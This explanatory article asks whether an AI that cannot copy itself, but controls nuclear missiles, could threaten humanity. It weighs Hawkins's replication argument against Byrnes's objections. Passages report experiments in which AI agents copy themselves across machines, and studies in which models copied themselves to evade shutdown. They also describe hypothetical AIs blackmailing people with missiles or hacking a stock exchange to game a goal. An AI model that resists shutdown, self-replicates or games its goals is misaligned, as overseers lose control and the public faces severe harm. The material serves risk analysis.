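# Can an AI that cannot copy itself threaten humanity's survival, and what would control of nuclear missiles change?

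## What counts as an existential threat, self-replication and launch authority

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. One disputed view, best known from the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, is that a machine can threaten humanity's survival only if it can replicate itself, as a virus or a living species does. The usual counterexample is a machine that cannot replicate but has been given control of a state's nuclear missiles. It could start a nuclear war without replicating, and the question is whether that makes it a threat to humanity's survival.

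The question is hard to answer as worded because its terms are imprecise. In ordinary speech, "the end of the world" could mean a war that killed half of humanity or one that killed everyone. "Self-replication" could mean a program copying its own files or a factory building more factories. A president with a launch code and an officer with a launch key both have some control over missiles.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe, collapse and global catastrophe

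Definitions of human extinction vary. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, notes in a risk assessment for the US government that some accounts require a population of zero, while some researchers count anything under 5,000 survivors as extinction. The 5,000 threshold presumably suits forecasting studies, where a forecast of extinction should still count as correct if a few scattered survivors with poor prospects remain. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) distinguish between direct and indirect causes of extinction in nuclear war. A direct cause kills everyone, while an indirect cause leaves people alive but removes what they need to survive, for instance by making land uninhabitable, so that the species dies out over a number of years.

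The term "existential catastrophe" covers human extinction and also any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, so one can happen even if people survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the concept its usual form, and in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) he sorts such catastrophes into four classes. Besides extinction, the class that matters most for nuclear weapons is permanent stagnation. It includes what he calls unrecovered collapse, in which the survivors lose much of today's economic and technological capability and never get it back. In the other two classes, a civilisation reaches the highest level of technology but is badly flawed when it gets there or is ruined afterwards.

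Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so what is catastrophic is dying out early. Who belongs to humanity is also open to some argument. Bostrom includes all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so a surviving machine civilisation might qualify, but in the dispute about missiles the word means people.

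US law uses the narrower meaning. Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) defines existential risk only as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Vold and Harris found few scholars who restrict the term in this way. A legislator and a philosopher may therefore disagree about whether a permanent dark age is "existential" even if they agree about what would happen in it.

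Civilisational collapse is the breakdown of states, trade and food supply over most of the world, with survivors who might recover. RAND describes it as a fairly rapid process in which societies break down and lose their stability, generally with large-scale death, economic decline and the disintegration of governments. There is no agreed death toll at which a disaster becomes a collapse. RAND calls the processes behind recovery poorly understood. A collapse can also lead to extinction later, because the survivors may be unable to stop a threat that a working civilisation could have dealt with, such as an asteroid, or may use nuclear materials or pathogens they still have.

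Global catastrophe is the broadest of these terms, and its boundary is the most arbitrary. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, gives two common thresholds. One is 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and the other is the death of 10% of the world's population (more than 800 million people today). Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, use a lower threshold of one million deaths across several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. Several past events meet the 10-million-death threshold, including the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920.

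| Outcome | Rough scale of deaths | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | At least 1 million, 10 million or 10% of humanity, depending on the author | Usually possible |
| Civilisational collapse | No agreed figure, but very large numbers over most of the world | Possible, not certain |
| Existential catastrophe | No minimum; the test is a permanent loss of prospects | None |
| Human extinction | Everyone, or all but a few thousand | None |

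The outcomes overlap. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, and a collapse becomes an existential catastrophe if nobody ever rebuilds.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, shows how a global catastrophe, human extinction and an existential catastrophe differ. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills 100%. With today's population, the 99% war would leave about 80 million people alive, roughly the population of Germany. That war would be a global catastrophe but not human extinction. Nobody could tell on the day it ended whether it was also an existential catastrophe, because that would depend on what the survivors and their descendants managed to rebuild.

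Parfit thought the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who would have been born later. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people at a time can live on Earth, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, the future holds at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives of normal length (ten thousand trillion). Even people who find such sums unpersuasive need to distinguish human extinction from the destruction of civilisation, because an argument that an AI that cannot copy itself could not cause extinction may not show that it could not destroy civilisation.

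### Three meanings of self-replication

In software copying, an AI system makes a working copy of its program and model on another computer. A modern AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a program uses to turn inputs into outputs. The system would have to get access to the program and weights, find a second computer with enough memory and suitable processors, move the files there and start the program, without a person carrying out any step. The copies can spread only to computers that people have built and keep powered.

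People also routinely copy AI systems. A company that offers a model to the public runs it on many computers at once. An army could install the same missile-control program in five bunkers in case one burned down. There may be a great many copies, but the operators decide how many.

Physical self-reproduction is much harder. Machines would have to make more machines like themselves from raw materials, without people. They would need to mine and refine ore, generate power, make chips and motors, assemble the parts, and replace the machines that wear out. Bostrom mentions an extreme version in passing, the "von Neumann probe", a hypothetical self-replicating spacecraft that an advanced civilisation could presumably use to colonise space. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on the theory of self-reproducing machines.

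A system "without self-replication capacity" can neither copy its own software nor physically reproduce itself. Several copies may still exist, because its operators can install it on as many machines as they like. The two abilities are separate, since a program that could copy its weights to a rented server might still be unable to manufacture even a simple part such as a screw. The claim that AI is dangerous only if it can replicate is therefore ambiguous, and the difference matters because a system might be able to copy its software long before any factory could run without people.

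### What an intercontinental ballistic missile is

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile that carries nuclear warheads between continents in about half an hour. The usual definition requires a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. Its rocket engines burn for the first few minutes and lift the payload out of the atmosphere. The warheads then coast under gravity, which is why the missile is called "ballistic", and hit their targets at several kilometres per second. Some ICBMs carry one warhead, and others carry several that can fly to separate targets. States keep them in underground silos or on large mobile vehicles. Nobody can call an ICBM back after launch. The world's nuclear forces also include ballistic missiles on submarines, and bombs and cruise missiles on aircraft. Maas and colleagues note that the United Kingdom has only sea-based nuclear weapons, so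 an AI that controlled every British launcher would control no ICBMs.

### Authority, ability and influence

Launch authority is the recognised right to order the use of nuclear weapons, while technical ability is the means to launch a missile. One person rarely has both. A head of state may have the authority but be unable to fire anything by hand, because the order has to pass through officers and equipment, under procedures that differ between the United States and Russia. A missile crew can turn the keys but has no right to do so on its own decision. Someone with neither authority nor technical ability can still influence the decision to launch. For example, an analyst who tells the head of state that an attack is under way may do more than anyone else to bring about a launch.

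A machine could fill any of these positions. Maas and colleagues discuss several of them in their survey of AI and nuclear command and control, the system of sensors, communications, weapons and people that a state uses to order nuclear strikes and prevent unauthorised ones.

An AI system would have launch authority if a state allowed it to approve launches. It might gain the ability without the authority through a cyberattack, by breaking into the command system and setting off an unauthorised launch. Influence is broader, and could include drawing up target lists, feeding leaders false or distorted information, or speeding up a conflict so much that they have only minutes to think. Maas and colleagues extend the concern to the electrical grids on which the command system depends.

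The combination of positions a machine holds matters as much as each position. If a machine has the authority to order a launch but officers must carry it out, a person can still refuse. Under sole control, which the counterexample assumes, one system can both decide on a launch and carry it out, and no person can refuse. The opposite is a human in the loop, where a person must decide before anyone or anything uses the weapon. This rules out sole control but not influence. If a machine provides all the evidence and there is very little time to decide, the person still makes the decision but has to rely on the machine's information.

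### From machine to launch, damage and survival

For a machine in a bunker to end humanity, four things must happen. The machine must first gain authority, ability or influence. A launch must follow, whether from a fault, a false alarm, a human order or the machine's own aims. The launch and any retaliation by other states must then cause global damage. Finally, either everyone must die or the survivors must never recover.

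Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, give a simple way to do the arithmetic for such a chain. They write the probability that a given risk leads to extinction as

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. For the missile machine, c covers both its position and the launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 1 in 100, g is 1 in 2 and e is 1 in 100. The probability of a global catastrophe is then 1 in 200 and the probability of extinction 1 in 20,000. Halving any one of the factors halves the probability of extinction, and if any factor is zero, so is the product.

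If only self-replicating machines are an existential danger, at least one of these factors must be close to zero for a machine that cannot copy itself. The missile counterexample mainly challenges the claim that g is close to zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish cascading risks, which grow through many moderate steps as an epidemic does, from leverage risks, which grow enormously in very few steps. Copying would make a machine's effects cascade. Nuclear war is one of their examples of a leverage risk, because a few individuals linked to a larger chain of command can start it.

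The factor e matters separately because a global disaster can still miss people in remote places. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe several ways in which a catastrophe could kill the survivors too. If a false alarm starts a nuclear war and the smoke cools the planet, the danger is loss of habitat, because people can no longer grow enough food. If the war instead destroys civilisation beyond repair, the danger is loss of capability, because those who remain could die in a later disaster that an advanced society would easily have avoided. They also describe agency risk, in which an actor deliberately tries to kill everyone. A machine attempting this would have to keep working after the missiles had landed.

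## The argument that only self-copying machines threaten humanity

Jeff Hawkins co-founded Palm Computing and later Numenta, a company that tries to build machine intelligence on principles taken from the brain. In a 2014 talk, he said that AI is not inherently dangerous but that the ability to self-replicate is (*Reverse engineering the neural cortex*, 2014). A few months later, *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015) quoted him making a stronger claim. He said that the technology his field was then creating would not lead to self-replicating robots with "uncontrollable intentions", that there would be no intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which machines keep making themselves smarter), and that "There is no existential threat." He was speaking of the coming decades, and he added that people could easily change direction if new threats appeared.

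Hawkins makes the fuller case in *A Thousand Brains*, his 2021 book on how the brain works. He treats replication, motivation and intelligence as separate, and ranks self-replication as a far greater threat to humanity than machine intelligence. He defended the same position that year in *Jeff Hawkins*, a long interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

### Hawkins's argument as premises

Hawkins did not write the argument out as a list. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

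1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world. Such a model is like a map, which can show the way to a place but has no wish to go there.
2. Drives such as fear, ambition or the wish to survive come from evolution or from a designer. Evolution requires replication, so a machine that does not replicate has only the drives that its designers build in.
3. Designers can also build in safeguards, and they have no reason to make a machine that obeys its first instruction and ignores all later ones.
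4. Humanity is very hard to kill. To defeat every human effort to stop it, a machine would need control of most of the world's communications, production and transport.
5. Nearly all the existential risks that people can control involve self-replication.
6. So the thing to fear is self-replication, and intelligence by itself is not risky.

The first premise comes from Hawkins's theory of the brain. He places almost everything people call intelligence in the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and hunger, fear and other drives in older parts. In one of his illustrations, the neocortex calmly reports that there is food beyond a field where tigers live, and the older parts react to the tigers. A machine modelled only on the neocortex could make the same report but would have no part that reacts to the danger.

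Hawkins told Fridman that most people who worry about AI expect a machine to develop drives on its own once it is clever enough. He compared this to expecting a computer to add a register (a small storage unit inside the processor) to its own hardware, which no software can do. He thinks safeguards are ordinary engineering. His car, for example, follows his pedals until it detects that he is about to hit something, then brakes.

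In this argument, replication multiplies whatever harm a thing does and is the only process that could give machines drives that nobody designed. Hawkins's example for the fifth premise is an engineered virus, which he thinks could wipe out humanity without any intelligence. He defines self-replication strictly, so that nothing except the replicator may take part. A factory that needs human workers does not qualify unless the machine has duped them into helping. He doubted that anyone would, within a hundred years, build a factory that could build new factories, starting from mining the raw materials.

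These premises do not establish that *only* self-copying machines threaten humanity. Hawkins said "almost all", and he was speaking of risks that people can control, which excludes asteroids. He also told Fridman that AI is a dangerous technology and that people could apply it with very bad results, but he denies that an AI system would create an existential risk on its own. A single machine with missiles could be one of the exceptions that "almost all" allows for.

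### The machine that uses missiles for blackmail

In his book, Hawkins asks how a machine with a harmful goal might prevent people from stopping it, and he mentions blackmail as one way. If people put an intelligent machine in charge of nuclear weapons, it could threaten to blow everyone up unless they left it alone. He answers that we have the same worry about people, which is why no single person or organisation can control the whole internet and why launching a nuclear missile takes more than one person.

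The machine in this example never copies itself. Anyone could cut its power, but nobody dares to, so the threat protects it much as backup copies would. Hawkins's answer concerns whether people would ever let a machine get into such a position, and does not dispute that the threat would protect it. In the formula p = c × g × e, the rule that several people must agree lowers c, the probability that a catastrophe starts, but does not change g, the probability that the catastrophe becomes global. His reassurance about missiles therefore depends on a human procedure that a state could abandon. If one did, the machine's inability to copy itself would not make up for the lost safeguard.

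Anyone who cites the rule in response to the threat of a machine with sole control of nuclear missiles is claiming that no machine will have such control. The rule also offers little protection against a machine that only influences the people who can launch them.

Hawkins's first two premises support a better reply, which is that a machine without drives has no reason to blackmail anyone, however many missiles it controls. The strength of this reply depends on whether designers can choose a machine's goals, which his critics question.

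### What copying adds to a threat

Copying can make a threat grow, keep it going after the original has gone, and make it harder to shut down. The effect of growth is easiest to see with a simple bound:

total harm = number of units × harm per unit

The total harm from a group of copies is at most the number of copies multiplied by the harm each could do alone. The actual total may be lower because copies may target the same people or get in each other's way. A threat can therefore become large either because there are many copies or because each can do a lot of harm.

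A program that starts as one copy and doubles every week would have 2<sup>20</sup> copies, or 1,048,576, after 20 weeks. To kill 800 million people, the highest of the thresholds for a global catastrophe, each copy would have to cause about 760 deaths. To kill all eight billion people, each would have to cause about 7,600. Another week of doubling would halve both figures. A single machine would have to cause all 800 million deaths itself. An ordinary computer cannot do that, but one with an arsenal might, because the weapons enormously increase the harm one machine can cause.

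It is fair to ask whether the unit should be the machine or the warhead. If warheads are counted, the arsenal is also a large population. In a hypothetical arsenal of 1,000 warheads, each would have to cause an average of 800,000 deaths, directly or indirectly, for the total to reach 800 million. An AI that controls the missiles therefore does depend on a kind of multiplication, but it does not have to reproduce anything itself, because people built the warheads in factories years before they connected the AI.

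Growth also has limits that the weekly doubling ignores. The supply of suitable computers is finite, and people also remove copies. Suppose each copy makes *b* new ones a week and people remove a fraction *d* of the existing ones. The population then changes each week by a factor of

1 + *b* − *d*

With *b* = 1 and *d* = 0, the population doubles every week. With *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.6, it shrinks by a tenth every week, and about an eighth of it remains after 20 weeks. The ability to copy therefore doesn't guarantee growth, or even survival.

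Where the copies do survive, they make shutdown much harder, because people have to find every one if a single missed copy can start the process again. Suppose that people have a 99% chance of finding and stopping any given copy, and that each search succeeds or fails independently. The chance of stopping them all is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, with 100 copies, and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 copies. Real searches are not independent, since one software fix or one disconnected network might stop thousands of copies at once, but having more copies still makes it harder to stop them all.

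A missile machine has to keep working only until the launch, because nobody can recall an ICBM, and switching the machine off afterwards would not stop the missile. A machine that relies on copying may be easier to stop in this respect, because it gives its opponents more time. Halfway through its 20 weeks, the doubling program has only 1,024 copies, about a thousandth of the final number, and people who notice it then can still act.

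### Is replication necessary or sufficient?

Replication would be necessary if nothing could threaten humanity's survival without it, and sufficient if everything that replicates were such a threat.

The ability to self-copy is not sufficient to threaten humanity. The influenza virus of 1918 replicated very well and killed tens of millions of people, but it did not end civilisation. Cold viruses replicate all the time and kill few of the people they infect. A program that filled a million computers with copies of itself and did nothing else would waste electricity and inconvenience their owners. In the bound, a large number of units multiplied by almost no harm per unit is still a small total. Hawkins's engineered virus is frightening because it both spreads and kills.

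A machine with sole control of a large nuclear arsenal could cause a global catastrophe without copying itself. The missile example is less decisive for extinction, because some people might survive the war. Other existential catastrophes require neither missiles nor self-copying. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as one of AI's existential risks. The rulers of such a regime could install as many copies of their surveillance software as they liked, so the software would not need to copy itself.

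Researchers who study loss of control over AI generally treat copying as one dangerous ability among several. Grey and Segerie list it beside deception, power seeking, situational awareness (a system's knowledge of itself and its situation) and agency. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines eight such properties, including autonomous replication.

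A defender of Hawkins could reply that the missile machine is not a danger "on its own", since people built the weapons and connected them. That is true, but people would also have to build the first self-replicating machine, and Hawkins does not think this would make it safe. In the interview he urged people never to create one. By the same reasoning, human involvement at the start does not make the missile machine safe.

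Replication is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a global catastrophe. It multiplies the harm a machine can do, and it matters most for machines that can each do only a little.

### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts much of Hawkins's theory of the brain but rejects his conclusion about risk. He agrees that intelligence and motivation are separate, but argues that people will want machines with goals, as Hawkins himself does. Hawkins hopes that robots will one day prepare Mars for settlers, and robots without motivation would not do that work. Someone therefore has to give the machines goals, and Byrnes says that nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

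Byrnes sees two ways for it to go wrong. The first is that the written goal differs from the intended one. He imagines a company that puts a machine in charge and, under pressure from shareholders' lawyers, tells it only that a higher share price is good. For a year or two the machine makes sound business decisions. Meanwhile it learns that it could follow its instruction exactly by breaking into the stock exchange's computers and setting the price to any value, and that it would then have to stop anyone from putting the price back.

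The second is that the machine does not learn the goal as written. Byrnes describes a simple component that scores the plans proposed by a much more intelligent one. The scorer does not understand the plans, so it has to memorise which patterns of activity have led to good results, and what it memorises can come to differ from what its designers wanted. Byrnes offers Hawkins himself as an example, since *A Thousand Brains* describes with approval how the neocortex can thwart the older brain. Byrnes sees no reason to assume that an artificial neocortex will keep following the drives an engineer gives it, when a human one can work against the drives that evolution attached to it.

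His other objection is to Hawkins's assumption that a machine will want to copy itself only if somebody designs it to. Byrnes answers with instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can call for the same intermediate steps. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. If its owner is about to ask for tea instead, the robot can switch off its microphone so that it doesn't hear the request. The robot also can't fetch coffee if it is shut down, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. A spare copy on another computer is one way to do that, so the robot could have a reason to copy itself even if nobody gave it a drive to reproduce.

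Byrnes favours adding a module that detects and blocks copying, but he does not think such a simple safeguard would be enough. If the module is much less intelligent than the machine, a machine with a reason to copy itself will look for a way round it. If the module is just as intelligent, engineers face the problem of giving it the right motivation.

These objections weaken the second and third premises more than the link between copying and danger. In Byrnes's own story about the share price, the machine secretly spreads copies of itself around the internet. He and Hawkins agree that a self-copying machine would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether one could arise without anybody intending it. For a missile machine, the objection about badly specified goals is the more serious of the two, because a system ordered to "deter attack" might interpret the order in a way its designers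 never considered, and a single copy would be enough to cause a disaster.

### Missiles under faulty software

Some people who accept much of Hawkins's position still regard a machine in charge of missiles as an extinction risk. One contributor to an online forum argued that the danger of AI going rogue comes mostly from systems that replicate themselves, but that AI in direct control of nuclear weapons is dangerous because all software is bad. On this view, any unreliable program controlling the missiles would be dangerous for the same reason. The contributor also saw no good reason for a state to give AI such control.

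A software fault is a harder case for Hawkins than the blackmailer, because his first two premises concern motives and a fault has none. A program could launch missiles because of a wrong sign in an equation or a sensor reading that nobody had tested for, whether or not it was intelligent. His map analogy fits this problem rather well, since a map has no intentions, yet people can drive off a cliff by following a wrong one.

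Copies can matter here too, even though people make them. If an army installs the control program in five bunkers and each copy has an independent 1% chance a year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in a year is about 4.9%. If the army instead requires all five copies to agree before a launch, independent faults will almost never cause one. But identical programs have the same faults, and a shared fault could still make all five launch by mistake.

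The remedies also differ. People need to get a rogue agent's goals right or contain it, but for faulty software they need the usual precautions for a dangerous machine, such as testing, redundancy and a person who can refuse to launch. A state that worried only about rogue agents could conclude that its missile-control software had no goals of its own and still leave in a fault that launches the missiles.

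### Can AI systems already copy themselves?

The argument so far assumes that an AI may be unable to copy itself. This is still true of physical self-reproduction, but experiments since 2025 have made it doubtful for software copying. The results of those experiments depend heavily on what the researchers asked the models to do.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the whole task in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They built 32 AI systems, each from a language model and a program that let the model operate a computer, and told each one to create a running copy of itself on a second machine. The copy had to work separately from the original and respond to a greeting. Each system had ten attempts, with a time limit of two hours for the larger models and 40 minutes for the rest. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once. The two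 best each succeeded in seven attempts, and one with a model small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer succeeded in three.

With only ten attempts, seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 40% and 89%. The researchers also made the task easier than an escape by telling the systems to replicate, supplying the credentials for the second machine, and running everything in an isolated test environment on one physical server. They chose open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because a model that runs only on its developer's servers has no access to its own weights and cannot copy them.

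Pan and colleagues also found that more capable models succeeded more often. A model's success rate had a correlation of 0.69 with its average score on a broad public benchmark, and no system built on a model that scored below about 39 succeeded. Nobody had designed these models to replicate. The ability seems to have come with general skill at operating computers, which counts against the assumption that a machine can copy itself only if somebody designs it to.

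The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests advanced models on skills that a self-replicating system would need, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations of these skills. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions.

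A system can score well on each separate skill and still be likely to fail at a task that requires all of them. If a task required four skills in succession and the system had a 60% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete the task about 13% of the time (0.6<sup>4</sup>). It might do better if it could retry failed steps, and worse if an early mistake led to its detection.

Uuk and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence in October 2026, found that the results of Pan's team conflicted with those from RepliBench. They therefore rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", a rating that describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the ability is. They noted that neither study showed a system replicating over a long period without human help against realistic obstacles. However, they stopped searching for studies in August 2025, and the models they cover date from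 mid-2025 or earlier.

Newer results have filled part of that gap. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests in which a model no longer received access to the second computer. It had to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and leave a working copy of a model there. Palisade Research ran the tests on four open-weight Qwen models and six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some models refused in some runs, so the success rate depends on whether those runs count.

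| Model | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0 of 26 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A Qwen model's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
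| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | A Qwen model's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A Qwen model's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | A Qwen model's | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | A Qwen model's | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0 of 127 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | A Qwen model's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest figure, 81%, but it installed somebody else's model because it cannot reach its own weights, so this was not strictly self-replication. The best result for a model that copied its own weights was 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 did show that it had the skill, though, and Anthropic's models went from 6% to 81% in nine months.

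Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies, which growth requires. Given one instruction, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a computer in Canada to one in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and the researchers ended it after the third step. In separate laboratory runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one attempt, all three steps would succeed about once in a thousand tries. But a copy that fails can try again, so repeated attempts may matter more than the success rate of a single one.

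Each target in these tests had one simple weakness and no further defences, and nobody was trying to find or remove the copies. The researchers therefore learned something about *b* in the growth factor 1 + *b* − *d*, but only under favourable conditions and with *d* kept at zero. Even the smaller models that copied themselves needed a powerful data-centre processor for each copy, so a million copies would need a million of these processors, which are much scarcer than computers in general.

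Whether a model would copy itself without an instruction is a separate question. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automatic process keeps shutting down services that an AI agent is running, so the agent has a practical reason to make more copies. Results from similar tests give Byrnes some support. Pan and colleagues saw cases in which a system working on an unrelated task discovered that people meant to shut it down, then copied itself to another machine. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they had the access to do so and were under operational pressure.

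Those researchers designed their tests to elicit the behaviour. The law firm CMS, summarising AISI's report in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), says there is no evidence yet of models attempting to self-replicate spontaneously. So Byrnes has evidence that copying can emerge as a means to another goal, but not that it does so in ordinary use.

Developers now give copying less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues record that Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. Pan's team, by contrast, calls it one of the few red lines that AI should not cross. This disagreement, like the one about Hawkins, is about how much copying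 matters compared with what a single system can do.

The abilities of an AI in a missile bunker would depend more on its connections than on its skill. Even a very capable model cannot copy itself if its computer has no connection to another suitable machine, while a crude program can launch missiles if it has a working link to the launch equipment. An AI "without self-replication capacity" could therefore be a modern model that its operators have isolated from everything except the launch equipment, and isolating it would not reduce the harm it could cause through that link.

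## Why many doubt that robots will threaten humanity soon

Only robots could free self-copying software from its dependence on people, but many roboticists doubt that they will soon. These roboticists usually argue that robots are clumsy, unreliable and few, and that people run the factories that make them and could stop production. Most of these doubts predate the current boom in robot manufacturing, so figures from 2026 are a fair test of them. Armed drones most seriously challenge these doubts, because factories already make them by the million and armies already use them to kill.

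### Dexterity and reliability

In *5 reasons robots aren't going to take over the world* (2018), the roboticists Krüger and Dolriis predicted that robots would stay clearly recognisable as machines for at least two decades. They argued that working robots had clumsy hands, that the better hands in laboratories broke too easily, and that no artificial skin matched the touch sensors in human skin. Engineers would not have known how to control even good hands and skin, because nobody understood how children learn, over years, to handle objects. Krüger and Dolriis also thought that speech and object recognition worked well only in controlled settings. Their own robot, for homes for the elderly, avoided most of these problems by doing only simple jobs such as moving laundry.

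Speech and object recognition have improved enough since then that they are no longer a major obstacle. Robot hands have improved too. According to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026), a spin-off of the robot maker AgiBot has produced more than 15,000 dexterous hands and launched one with touch sensors over its whole surface. These are the manufacturer's claims, and the production figure does not measure how well the hands work.

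Reliability is a bigger problem. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), which summarises data from the market research firm Counterpoint, attributes most of the recent growth in humanoid robots to theme parks, shops and reception desks. In factories and warehouses, companies are still trying to prove that the robots can do the work. Round-the-clock service in shops exposes faults that laboratory tests miss. Toyota, one of the world's largest carmakers, has had seven humanoids at work in a Canadian plant since April, according to Világgazdaság's *400 ezer új kolléga érkezik a Toyotához, egyikük sem kér fizetést* (2026).

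Robots that rarely fail can still need a lot of human help. Suppose a robot performs one operation a minute and gets stuck once in every 1,000 operations. It will need help about every 17 hours, which one technician could easily manage. In a factory with 1,000 such robots, one will get stuck every minute on average. The factory needs either a permanent repair crew or other robots that can free the stuck ones, and those will sometimes get stuck as well.

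The doubt about robots' dexterity has weakened since 2018, but the doubt about whether they can work for long periods without people mostly stands. Both have little bearing on whether robots could carry out violence, because a flying bomb only has to reach its target and doesn't need the good hands required to repair a power station.

### How many robots there are

The consultancy Omdia estimates that factories shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to WAM's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). Shipments have grown very fast since then, although counts differ. For the first half of 2026, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites a worldwide total of 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, up from 5,100 a year earlier. Counterpoint counted over 22,000 in the same six months, according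 to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000, as 廖 (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. That exceeds Counterpoint's worldwide count, so the two must be counting different machines.

Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of humanoid robots to reach 60,000 in 2026 and half a million by 2030, which would require growth of about 70% a year. Half a million humanoids would be only one for every 16,000 people. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026) notes that few of the humanoids working today do much of economic value.

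Other robots are much more common. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in use, with more than 600,000 installed in 2025. Most are arms fixed to a factory floor, so they could hardly attack anyone outside the factory. Toyota may need about 400,000 more robots from 2028, but La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) reports that most would be conventional industrial machines and that the company has not approved a budget.

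There are too few robots that can walk about and use tools to expect a threat from them in the next few years. That could change in the 2030s, because a population that grows by 70% a year becomes about 200 times larger in a decade.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

As long as people build the robots, robots are not reproducing, even if their numbers grow. In the late 1940s John von Neumann asked whether a machine could, in principle, build another machine as complicated as itself. This seemed impossible, because a machine that builds from a plan would need a plan of itself, which would have to include the plan, and so on without end.

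Von Neumann avoided this regress by using the plan in two ways. His design has four parts:

- a constructor, which can build any machine from a description of it
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller

The controller first has the constructor read the description and build a new constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the description, and puts the duplicate into the new machine. The new machine then has all four parts and can repeat the process. The description does not have to contain itself, because the machine copies it separately. Living cells similarly read their DNA to make proteins and copy it when they divide, but biologists worked out the structure of DNA only in 1953.

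Von Neumann showed that a machine could copy itself in principle, but he left open whether a real one could do the industrial work required. In his first version, he imagined the machine floating among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts. A later one existed only as a pattern on a mathematical grid. Neither of these models included work such as mining ore or making motors.

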